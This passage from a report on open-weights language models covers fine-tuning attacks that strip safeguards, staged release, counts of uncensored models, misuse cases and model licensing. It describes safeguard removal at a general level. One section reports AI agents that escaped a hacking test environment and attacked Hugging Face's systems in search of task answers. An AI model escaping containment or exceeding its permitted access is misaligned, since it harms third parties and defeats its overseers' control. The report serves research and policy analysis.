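| VAA on Zephyr | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

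Vaccine failed completely in this run, because the attacked model became both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is supposed to make the model collapse, but the attacked model lost only about 7 points of ability. With VAA, the attack on Qwen3 reduced the model's performance to roughly the level of guessing, so the attacker gained little.

VAA on Zephyr was the one clear success, since harmfulness stayed low at every intensity. But the defended model was already much less useful at release than the undefended Zephyr, which scored 0.664 on the ability questions. Casper and colleagues likewise report that defences that withstand several rounds of fine-tuning tend to seriously damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

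The "72 out of 72" result is weaker than it sounds, because it counts even a rise of 0.022. The comparison with undefended models is more informative, and it shows that the defences differed a good deal from one model to another. The team ran each combination only once, with one set of attack data, and tested none of the methods that rely mainly on scrambling activations. The attack made only three passes through the data, so VAA's success on Zephyr might not have lasted under a longer attack.

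Still, the findings agree with earlier work. Qi and colleagues showed that changes as minor as a different random seed could overturn the favourable results reported for two of these defences. Casper and colleagues found that people who propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred steps. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that interventions that take less compute and involve no training can also defeat safeguards built to resist fine-tuning.

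Filtering has the better record so far, but the results aren't directly comparable. O'Brien's team tested filtering by trying to teach a model biology it lacked, while Zloczower's team tried to restore compliance in models that had probably learned much of the relevant material, which is easier for an attacker.

### Releasing a model in stages

If no safeguard reliably survives modification, a developer can at least learn more about a model before giving up control of it. In a staged release, the developer might first give access to a few testers, then offer the model as a service, and publish the weights only if it finds nothing alarming in the earlier stages. Until it publishes the weights, it can still add safeguards or cancel the release.

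Moonshot offered K3 as a service for 11 days before publishing the weights, and K3.1 Pro for about 12. Eleven days was long enough for UK AISI and CAISI's preliminary assessment, but probably too short for outsiders to study how well a model of that size resists retraining, even if Moonshot had given them the weights.

A fine-tuning API could serve as an intermediate stage. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using one for this purpose would not usually want to block harmful training data, because the aim would be to see what people are likely to do with the weights, and customers might hide their intentions from a strict filter. The developer would have to watch customers closely, since it would be letting them make harmful models on its own servers.

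Developers can also release only part of a model. In split deployment, some layers run on the user's computer and the rest stay on the developer's server. The two computers have to exchange data for every token the model writes, which makes it slower. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the withheld layers or train substitutes for them. This is easy when the withheld part is small, but researchers don't yet know how the difficulty grows with the size of the model.

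A developer could also encrypt the model so that it can run without revealing its weights. Existing systems can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and K3 is tens of thousands of times larger. Another option is to tie a model to particular secure chips, but many users don't have such hardware.

Once the weights are public, the developer has few options. It can stop offering the download, which may slow the model's spread, or release a safer and better model in the hope that people will switch. But people who want the old model for its lack of safeguards have no reason to switch.

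### The research agenda

Casper and colleagues sort 16 open problems into five groups, three of which cover filtering, tamper resistance and staged release. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rate filtering as one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open weights. The other is an audit with full access to the model, including attempts to fine-tune it for harmful purposes.

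Such testing is the fourth group on the agenda. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only one leading open-weights model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They warn that without common tests, developers could add superficial safeguards that score well but fail against a different attack. Nobody has worked out which attacks a good test should include, and trying every combination would cost too much.

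Another idea is to teach a model false information about dangerous procedures, so that an attacker who removed the refusals would get confident instructions that don't work. At present, these false beliefs don't reliably hold up when someone asks about the subject differently, and they can distort related knowledge. ThinkEval found similar problems in its tests of edited facts.

The fifth group of problems is about tracing models after release. A developer can build a watermark into the weights, either as a pattern in the numbers or as an unusual response to particular inputs. Watermarks that depend on the program that generates the text are less useful here, because users can replace that program. Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to test whether one descends from the other, and have reconstructed family trees of models this way. These methods don't prevent misuse, and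 someone who makes an effort can get around them, but they could help show which models people modify and what those models become.

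## What published models and incident reports show

People who remove a model's safeguards often publish the modified model, usually on Hugging Face and under a name that indicates the change. Researchers can therefore count many of these models without running them, but finding out what people do with them is much harder.

### Counting models with safeguards removed

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The team searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 repositories, the pages where people publish models or datasets. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The rest were 3,471 original models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges with other models and 178 malicious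 datasets. No person checked the sorting, so its error rate is unknown.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) ran a similar keyword search up to 9 September 2025 and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. One of the search terms was "roleplay", so the count probably includes some models whose safeguards nobody had meant to remove.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for models whose safeguards had been removed, including those that don't advertise it. They linked 17,104 models to the models and datasets they came from, and trained a classifier to infer from these links whether a model had safeguards. For example, a model trained on a collection of harmful answers probably has none, even if its description doesn't say so.

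| Study | Latest data | Models found | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies | Not given |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 repositories | 43.1 million |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 models | About 179 million (15,461 per model on average) |

The largest download figure, 179 million, is the least useful one here because Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had them. The ten most downloaded models account for about 85 million of those downloads. They include Mistral's first 7-billion-parameter model and several GPT-Neo models from before ChatGPT, which people had many reasons to download. The count also includes R1 1776, which Perplexity retrained to discuss Chinese politics, not to help with crimes.

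Sokhansanj's total of 43.1 million downloads comes closer to measuring demand for modified models, although download figures were missing for about a tenth of the repositories. The total is only slightly higher than the 38.4 million downloads of one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 prominent open models between November 2023 and March 2026. The periods differ, but models with their safeguards removed seem to make up a small part of all downloads.

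Most of these models usually behave as their names suggest. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models with 50 unsafe prompts. On average, they complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the models they had counted with 55 harmful prompts. These models answered 69% without a recognisable refusal, compared with 23% for models with safeguards.

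### Where the modified models come from

Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are the most common starting points, each accounting for roughly 30% of the modified models and copies, based on 10a Labs' percentages. The share of new repositories containing models built on Chinese base models rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has stayed near half since. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide availability rather than a preference for Chinese models. Some of the most productive accounts it identified still work mainly with Western models.

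In late 2025, someone published a program that automates the removal of refusals. People had been publishing about 89 originals a month, and over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month. The number of accounts producing them grew from about 640 to more than 1,055.

Most of the published models are small. About 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop or a consumer graphics card. Volunteers compress the models to make them easier to run. Other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of one account's 192 original models, or more than nine per model, compared with an average of about two for the remaining originals.

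10a Labs gives no separate figure for reasoning models, and a model's family name doesn't show whether it is one, because Llama and Qwen each include models that write out long reasoning and models that don't. In Sokhansanj's data, 429 repositories, or 5%, derive from Qwen3, whose models can usually reason before answering. That count leaves out the distilled R1 models and others, so the true share of reasoning models was probably higher, and it may have grown since. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel reported in an opinion article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards had appeared since its release.

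Sokhansanj suggests that reasoning training might make safeguards harder to remove. The evidence is that the share of modified models based on Phi, a family Microsoft trained specially for reasoning, fell from 3.5% before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards. A simpler explanation is that fewer people wanted a modified Phi. Laboratory evidence also counts against the suggestion, since Yong and Bach found that a Phi model trained to reason lost most of its refusals without anyone trying to remove them.

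### The Financial Times test

In May 2026 the Financial Times tested modified models with Alice, an AI safety group. The Irish Times reprinted the report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, and the model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to answer. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

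The test confirms outside a laboratory that removing refusals takes little time or skill. It doesn't establish how much the answers would help a criminal, because the article doesn't report whether they were correct or whether the same information was easy to find elsewhere. Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 also don't write out long reasoning before they answer.

Google called the technique a known challenge for all open models and said it tests its models rigorously before release. Meta declined to comment.

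The maker of the software used in the test told the newspaper that people had created more than 3,500 models with it, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Nobody has confirmed those numbers. 10a Labs found only about 1,500 new original models, made by any method, between the software's release and early March, so the 3,500 may include compressed copies or models published since.

### Misuse traced to an open-weights model

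Investigators can connect a crime to an open-weights model only if they know which model the criminal ran. Operators of malicious services sometimes name the model themselves, because a lack of safeguards attracts customers.

*Malla* (2024), an earlier study by some of Lin's team, examined 212 malicious services and projects and identified eight language models behind them. Two projects used Pygmalion-13B, an open model without safeguards. The service FreedomGPT used a modified version of Meta's Llama 2 model, with "Uncensored" in the modified version's name. But DarkGPT, which also advertised its lack of censorship, used one of OpenAI's closed models of the time. In the study's tests, two closed OpenAI models wrote better malicious code and phishing messages than the two open models.

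Lin and colleagues later searched seven directories of AI tools and found 52 web applications built on models without safeguards. The applications offered sexual role-play, some of it involving children, as well as hacking help and malicious code. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. On three underground forums, the team found 32 listings about such models, including advice from experienced users on building cheap substitutes for criminal chatbots. Two of those chatbots, WormGPT and EscapeGPT, had reportedly run on GPT-J, an early open model that the team counts among those without safeguards.

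On the code-sharing site GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a model with its safeguards removed. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The others could have legitimate uses. One developer had published both a hacking assistant and a malware generator, built on the same modified model. 10a Labs could identify the models fairly reliably because the applications' code or instructions usually name them.

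An application's existence doesn't show that anyone has used it to commit a crime. The 1,643 applications averaged about seven stars each (a star is GitHub's form of bookmark), so many probably had few users. 10a Labs also found that the number of new applications began to rise quickly in mid-2025, after modified models had become easier to install but before the surge in those models. It concludes that ease of installation matters more than the number of models available. That is plausible, but AI applications of every kind may have multiplied over the same period.

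Many of these cases involved white-box access indirectly, because one person changed a model's weights and published the result, and others built services on it without changing anything themselves. GPT-J had not been trained to refuse requests, so there were no refusals to remove. The models named in these cases date from before DeepSeek-R1, so the cases provide little evidence of how criminals use reasoning models.

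### Why the record for image models is stronger

There is better evidence for image models that people modify open weights and cause serious harm with them. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weights image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse online.

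*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied the forum 4chan, where people share models for making sexual images of real people without their consent. A single public platform hosted 98.7% of the shared models for sexual content, and it serves as an archive for models that other sites have removed. The study concludes that platforms should concentrate on stopping harmful models from appearing, because deleting them later achieves little.

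This record may not be a good guide to language models. Sokhansanj left image models out of the count because they tend to have far fewer parameters, so people have long been able to run and modify them at home. The harms also arise differently. A synthetic abuse image is illegal in itself, and an analyst who finds one can examine it for signs of how it was made. Instructions written by a language model cause physical harm only if someone follows them, and there may then be no sign that a model was involved.

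Sexual text is probably the closest parallel, because the model's output is again the harmful material. Small language models also run on ordinary computers now, so model size is less of a barrier to misuse than it once was.

### Hugging Face's use of an open model

Open weights have also helped defenders. Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says an autonomous system carried out the entire attack. The agents reached some internal datasets and login credentials, but the company found no sign that they tampered with the models it hosts for the public.

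To analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, investigators first sent the logs to leading closed models through commercial APIs. The company, quoted in The Stack, said this failed because the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work.

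Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*, the AI analysis took hours instead of the days the company would have expected. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's systems. Neither advantage required changing the model's weights. The version Z.ai released refused very little, as the government and SaferAI tests had also found.

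Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this story, since its business depends on open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that such models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". But the refusals are a real problem for defenders, because they have to handle the same code as attackers.

Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) describes the argument that followed the breach. Nvidia cited the breach when it announced an alliance to promote open models for cyber defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open access could in some cases help attackers more than defenders, and that rigorous tests before release should settle the question.

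One incident can't show which side benefits more overall. Closed developers could also prevent the refusals without publishing weights, by giving verified defenders access to less restricted models. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already reserve their strongest cyber models for approved users. However, defenders using these models would still have to send sensitive data to another company during an attack.

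The attackers turned out to be closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, which OpenAI had been testing on hacking tasks with their safeguards switched off. The agents escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face in search of the answers to the tasks. Hugging Face didn't know this when it published its disclosure, and wrote that the attacker might have used either a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. OpenAI (2026) published its notice about the incident on 21 July.

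A company with considerable AI expertise couldn't tell from thousands of recorded actions whether the model behind an attack was open or closed. OpenAI could identify its own models because it had been running them. If a criminal had used GLM-5.2 on private hardware, no developer would have had logs to check.

### Why the evidence is incomplete

The companies behind closed models can report the abuse they find on their own servers, but the developer of an open-weights model learns nothing from downloaded copies. WYSU (2026) gives this as the reason it is hard to get a full picture of how people use such models.

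Counts of detected abuse are an unreliable way to compare open and closed models, because they depend partly on how closely anyone is looking. A closed model may have many reported cases because criminals favour it, or only because its developer looks for abuse carefully, while an open model may have few because few people misuse it or because nobody is in a position to notice.

Download figures don't show how many people use these models. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download a model. Someone who downloads the same model to a new cloud machine every day adds 365 to the count in a year. An application with 14,000 customers may need only one download, and copies that people share privately aren't counted. Commercial hosts could supply better figures, but they seldom offer uncensored models. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter.

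The counts of models are also incomplete. 10a Labs covered Hugging Face and public GitHub projects, so it missed private collections and Chinese platforms such as ModelScope. None of the studies include criminals who remove a model's safeguards and tell nobody. A state or a well-organised gang would have good reason to keep this secret, so the published models are probably better evidence about hobbyists than about the most dangerous users.

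Even a complete list wouldn't let anyone withdraw the models on it. After 10a Labs collected its data, one account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but other people's copies remained available. 10a Labs notes that three accounts, including that one, made 52% of all the compressed copies it found, so action against a few such accounts would have a larger effect than removing the originals one by one. Such action would make new copies harder to find, but it couldn't delete copies people had already saved on their own computers.

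## Licences, adapters and the right to modify

A developer can't stop people from changing weights they have downloaded, but it can set out what it permits in a licence published with the model. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache-2.0, and DeepSeek released R1 under MIT. Both are permissive licences, long used for ordinary software, that let people use, change and redistribute a work with few conditions. Meta and Moonshot wrote their own licences for Llama and Kimi K3.

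### Apache-2.0 clause by clause

The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) first grants rights under copyright. Anyone who receives the work may copy, adapt, display, distribute and sublicense it, anywhere in the world and free of charge. *Licence Profile*, a commentary on the licence, notes that this list follows the rights US copyright law gives to authors. The grant is irrevocable, so if OpenAI took down the gpt-oss weights, people with copies would keep the right to modify and share them.

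The Apache-2.0 licence doesn't restrict what a model can be used for. Someone who uses an Apache-2.0 model to write scam emails may be committing a crime, but isn't breaching the licence.

The next grant covers patents. If a developer has patented a way of routing tokens to experts and publishes a model that uses it, users can run and retrain that model without paying for the patent, but they can't use the patented method in an unrelated model. A user who sues someone, claiming that the model infringes the user's own patents, loses this patent licence but keeps the copyright licence.

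The conditions in section 4 apply only to people who distribute the model. They must include a copy of the licence, put prominent notices on the files they changed, and keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices. If the original came with a file called NOTICE, they must pass on the attributions in it. A researcher who retrains gpt-oss and keeps the result in the laboratory doesn't have to do any of this.

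The rule about changed files has some value for safety, because it should alert anyone who receives a retrained or edited model to the change. But the rule only requires a statement that someone changed the file, even if the change removed the model's refusals.

People who meet these conditions can put their own terms on their modifications, or on the modified model as a whole. A company could retrain gpt-oss and sell the result under a licence that forbids copying or military use. The original model would remain available under its existing licence. The company couldn't sell its version as an OpenAI product, because the licence allows use of the developer's trademarks only to describe where the work came from. The licence also excludes warranties and most liability, so users accept the risk that the model doesn't work.

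The MIT licence is much shorter and allows almost anything, provided that copies and substantial portions of the work include the copyright and permission notices. It doesn't mention patents or require people to mark what they changed. When DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT licence, it added that developers could use the outputs of its API to fine-tune and distil other models.

### Is an adapter a derivative work?

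Section 1 of Apache-2.0 defines a derivative work as one that is based on the original and whose changes amount to "an original work of authorship". It excludes works that "remain separable from" the original or merely link to its interfaces. For example, a program that calls a software library needs the library to run but isn't a modified version of it.

An adapter resembles that program in several ways. Its file contains none of the base model's weights, and removing it leaves the base model unchanged. It usually comes with a small settings file that names the base model.

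There are also reasons to treat the adapter as a derivative of the base model. Training computed every number in the adapter by running the base model and following its gradients, so the adapter derives from the base in the everyday sense. It is close to useless with any other model. An interface is normally a set of functions that a program offers to other programs, whereas an adapter changes the output of matrices inside the model.

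The argument that adapters fall outside the definition seems stronger. The wording joins separability and linking with "or", so an adapter that remains separable doesn't also have to meet the linking condition. The word "remain" refers to the finished work, not to how someone made it, and plenty of separable software is useless without the program it extends. There is also some doubt that numbers produced by an optimisation program are an original work of authorship. Still, the licence dates from 2004, and its drafters could not have had adapters in mind.

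Merging the adapter changes the answer, because the merged file contains an altered copy of the base model's matrices, and someone who receives only that file can't separate the adapter from it. If copyright protects the base, section 4's conditions then apply. The same distinction covers other ways of modifying a model. A steering vector shared as a small file is like an unmerged adapter, while a model with weights edited by ThinkEdit's formula is like a merged one.

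If the base model is licensed under Apache-2.0, it makes little difference whether an adapter is a derivative work. Even if it is, its developer can publish it on any terms and only has to include the licence and the relevant notices. The base model's licence matters much more when it has stricter terms.

### One adapter on four bases

Suppose a developer trains an adapter, labels it Apache-2.0 and publishes it. This is what other people can do with it, depending on the base model:

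| Base model | Adapter alone | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Apache-2.0 model, such as gpt-oss | Use, change or sell it for any purpose | The same, with the licence, existing notices and a notice on changed files; new terms allowed |
| Llama 3.3 | Share it under Apache-2.0, probably with a name starting with "Llama"; running it requires Llama and acceptance of Meta's terms | Share it only with Meta's agreement, notice and naming rule; follow Meta's use policy |
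| R1 distilled model built on Llama | The same as for Llama | The same as for Llama, with DeepSeek's MIT notice as well |
| Kimi K3 | Share it under Apache-2.0; running it requires K3, so K3's conditions for large companies apply | Share it with K3's notice; large model hosts need Moonshot's agreement and large products must display K3's name |

Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets people modify and redistribute the model, but distributors must pass on the agreement and display "Built with Llama". People who use the model or its outputs to train or improve another AI model must start that model's name with "Llama" if they distribute it. All users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement*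 (2024) has nearly identical terms, and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps the "Built with Llama" notice, the use policy and the 700-million threshold.

As between Meta and the developer, the developer owns the modifications. The developer can therefore offer the adapter's own numbers under Apache-2.0. The naming rule probably applies anyway, because it depends on what the developer used in training and not on whether the adapter is a derivative work. (One could argue that an adapter by itself isn't an "AI model", but a fine-tuned Llama seems to be exactly what the rule is aimed at.)

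An Apache-2.0 licence on an adapter can't cover the Llama base model. Someone who downloads the adapter still has to obtain Llama and comply with Meta's use policy to run it. Merging the adapter into Llama produces a file that includes Llama's weights, which the adapter's developer has no right to license under Apache-2.0.

The third case is the distilled 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which DeepSeek built by training Llama 3.3 on R1's outputs. Its licensing is easy to get wrong because people know R1 as an MIT model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the distilled models are subject both to MIT and to the licences of the models they started from. DeepSeek could license only its own contribution under MIT, so a developer who merges an adapter into the Llama version must also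 meet Meta's conditions. The distilled Qwen models have simpler terms, since Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache-2.0.

DeepSeek's own name for the model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, contains "Llama" but doesn't begin with it. Meta may have agreed to this privately, or it may not enforce its naming rule.

Distillation copies no weights, but a model's licence can still restrict it. Meta's Llama 2 licence prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. The Llama 3.3 licence allows this if people follow the naming rule, and DeepSeek allows it without a naming rule.

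Kimi K3's licence is stricter than Kimi K2's. For K2, Moonshot AI (2025) used the MIT text and added one condition, that products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. Willison notes that with K3 the company stopped calling its licence "modified MIT" and added a rule for large businesses that sell access to models.

Moonshot AI defines "Model as a Service" as giving other people access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that lets them control the inputs, parameters or training data. A company that runs such a service needs an agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 or a derivative for any commercial purpose, if the company and its affiliates have total combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months.

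The threshold counts all revenue, not only revenue from K3. A cloud company that earns $25 million a year, including $500,000 from selling access to language models, would need an agreement, apparently even if it sold access only to other models and used K3 in a separate product. A company with the same revenue that only builds K3 into fixed features of a legal research program wouldn't need one. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, almost all the cloud platforms that resell models are over the threshold.

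Neither this rule nor the display rule applies to internal use, or to people who use K3 through Moonshot or its certified partners. The licence requires users to obey the law but doesn't otherwise restrict what they use the model for.

K3's licence doesn't define derivative works, so it has no exclusion for separable ones. An adapter by itself probably isn't a copy or a "substantial portion" of K3, in which case it doesn't need to carry Moonshot's notice. A merged model clearly does need to carry the notice. A large host can't avoid the licence's conditions by keeping the adapter separate, because it still has to run K3 to use the adapter.

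### Does copyright protect weights?

All of this assumes the developer has rights in the weights to license. Copyright normally requires a human author. Courts protect source code, which programmers write, but a training program computes a model's weights. Chae and colleagues report that there is no settled precedent and think weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright. They take the same view of text that a model generates.

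A developer could reply that people chose the data, the design and the rewards. Copyright protects a photograph because of the photographer's choices, even though a machine produces the image. But those choices are visible in the photograph, whereas a choice of training data is only remotely connected to any one of R1's 671 billion parameters. The argument might be stronger for an adapter trained on a small set of carefully written examples. It seems weakest for an edit like ThinkEdit's, where a formula determines the new values.

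If copyright doesn't protect weights, users of an Apache-2.0 or MIT model would lose very little, because they wouldn't have needed permission to copy it. The patent licence in Apache-2.0 would still be useful. Developers who restrict what people do with a model would lose much more, since they would have to rely mainly on contract.

Copyright binds everyone, while a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose Anna accepts Meta's terms, downloads Llama and posts a copy on another site, and Ben downloads that copy without seeing the terms. If copyright protects the weights, Ben needs Meta's permission, which Meta offers only under its conditions. If it doesn't, Meta may have a claim against Anna, but to enforce its terms against Ben it would have to show that he had agreed to them.

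Meta tries to deal with this by treating use as agreement. Under the Llama 3.3 licence, a person accepts the terms by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model, and Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* does the same. A click is good evidence of agreement, but use alone is weaker evidence, and Chae and colleagues note that US courts have generally been sceptical about terms that a website only links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), an appeals court refused to hold a customer to such terms. Many people who use compressed or merged copies of Llama are probably in Ben's position.

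A developer may be able to enforce other rights. Moonshot's licence covers K3's code and documentation as well as its weights, and copyright does protect code. Trademark law can stop someone from selling a retrained model under the original developer's name. People whose writing is in the training data may have their own claims, which no licence on the weights can settle.

Courts have enforced the conditions of free software licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company copied files from a free program for controlling model railways and left out the notices that the licence required. The appeals court held that breaking such conditions could be copyright infringement, not merely breach of contract. The ruling helps developers when someone copies their AI model's code without the required notices. To rely on it for the weights, they would first have to convince a court that copyright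 protects weights.

### Licences that restrict use

A behavioural-use clause forbids particular uses of a model, whoever the user is. The licence for BLOOM, a large language model from the BigScience research project, prohibits using the model to defame or harass people. Llama's use policy similarly prohibits harassment, threats and bullying. Many licences with such clauses have "RAIL" in their names, short for Responsible AI Licence.

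*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) counted licences with behavioural-use clauses among 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. These licences covered 12.1% of models, and open-source licences covered 61.5%. The percentages must be shares of the roughly 650,000 models that had a licence, because 61.5% of 1.7 million is over a million, more than the number of licensed models. About 79,000 models therefore had restrictions on use.

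McDuff and colleagues say adoption is growing, but they also cite their own earlier finding that the share of restricted models had passed 20% after 18 months of growth from mid-2022. Unless the two studies counted differently, that share has since fallen, although the number of restricted models may still have risen.

The same team runs an online tool that generates licences of this kind. Each licence has 10 compulsory clauses, and the developer can add up to 15 more. Over 14 months, people made 308 licences with it, most often ones that allow only research. Developers often chose clauses against disinformation and seldom chose ones about activities that could cause death or injury. McDuff and colleagues suggest that such harm is harder to imagine from a text generator. People who seek out a tool for writing restrictions are not typical developers, so their choices are weak evidence of what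 most developers want.

Chae and colleagues examined the model cards, use policies and licences of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 425 had an explicit licence, 307 had a permissive one, and 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy. They describe DeepSeek's own licence, which restricts use, as covering its non-distilled models, but DeepSeek-R1 has an MIT licence instead.

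How binding a use policy is depends partly on how the developer attaches it. Meta writes its policy into the licence, so breaking the policy also breaks the licence. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the licences nor the model cards refer to it. Qwen models make up 96 of the 500, and most people who download them will probably never see the policy.

OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache-2.0 with a separate usage policy. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache-2.0 leaves no room for limits on use, because section 2 grants broad rights and section 4 lists all the conditions on redistribution. (They also cite section 9, which in fact deals with warranties, but the argument doesn't need it.) A person who broke the usage policy but met Apache-2.0's conditions would still have a valid copyright licence. To enforce the policy, OpenAI would have to show that the person had separately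 agreed to it.

Such a policy can still have some influence. A company that hosts the model can make the policy a rule for its own customers, and a business may follow it to protect its reputation.

Chae and colleagues also searched the 500 cards for safety terms. They found terms for information security in 288 and for weapons-related dangers in 256, but a card can mention a danger without reporting any test of it. Popular models were no better documented than others, since downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in documentation. The researchers propose a standard safety card that would name the models a developer built on, common templates for use policies, and new licences that incorporate those policies. Naming the earlier models would help with cases like the Llama-based R1. The new licences would fix the conflict with Apache-2.0, though a developer would still have to discover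 a breach before acting on it.

### How terms change as people reuse models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face as family trees. It links each model to the one it came from and compares the two models' descriptions, including their licence labels. Models can quickly become several steps removed from the original developer. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 147 models over five generations, and only 18 came directly from IBM's model.

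When the licence label changed between parent and child models, it tended to change from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones, or to copyleft licences (which require people to share modified versions on the same terms). For example, labels tended to change from the Llama 3 licence to Apache-2.0, and seldom the reverse. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply with licences. Carelessness could produce the same pattern, if people choose Apache-2.0 because it is the most familiar label.

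Changing a model's licence label isn't always a breach. Someone who modifies an MIT model can release the result under Apache-2.0 if they keep the MIT notice. Changing Llama's terms to Apache-2.0 is a problem when the file contains Llama's weights. An unmerged adapter doesn't contain them, so the Apache-2.0 label may be correct.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences further, from datasets to models and then to applications. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, and searched GitHub for programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. To exclude programs that only mentioned a model in a comment, they analysed the code and kept those that actually loaded one. This left about 136,000 projects. They then compared the type of licence at each stage:

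| Original type of licence | Models that kept the dataset's type | Applications that kept the model's type |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 82.8% | 91.9% |
| Non-commercial | 20.7% | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (same terms for derivatives) | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| AI licence with use restrictions | Not given | 0.4% |

Jewitt and colleagues conclude that in 35.5% of the steps from model to application, developers removed restrictive clauses by switching to permissive terms. The pattern is substantial, but the figure probably overstates how many developers broke a licence. Many programs on GitHub contain only code and download the model when someone runs them. A programmer can put such code under the MIT licence without changing the model's terms. The researchers found that AI licences commonly require an application to include the model's terms, even when its own code has a different licence. That duty is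 much less clear when the application doesn't include the model. They say they used a formal set of rules suited to a large audit and aren't offering a definitive legal interpretation.

Most of the conflicts would be easy to fix. The team built a program that recommends compatible licences, and it found a solution for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications.

Models and datasets labelled with a permissive licence often lack the documents that licence depends on. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) scanned the files of 1,015 datasets, 4,077 models and 16,408 applications, taken from supply chains in which all three were labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD). The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both the text and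 a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications.

Even when a model had both, only 5.75% of the applications built on it preserved its notice. Of the models that used a properly documented dataset, 27.59% kept its notice.

In this later audit, Jewitt and colleagues warn that people who rely on a licence label without the licence text may have no valid permission. That is possible, but a developer who labels a model "MIT" would struggle to persuade a court that it hadn't meant to permit copying. Lost information is probably the greater risk. If a model card omits the copyright notice, later users can't preserve it and may not know whose permission they need.

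Models without a licence label don't seem to have licence conflicts much more often than labelled ones. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half had no licence label. They trained classifiers to predict the missing labels from the models' configuration files and tags. Adding the predicted labels more than doubled the number of traceable chains, but the share of incompatible licence patterns, such as a non-commercial model followed by a commercial one, rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. These are shares of patterns, not necessarily of models, and a predicted licence doesn't give anyone permission to use a model.

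### Who a licence affects

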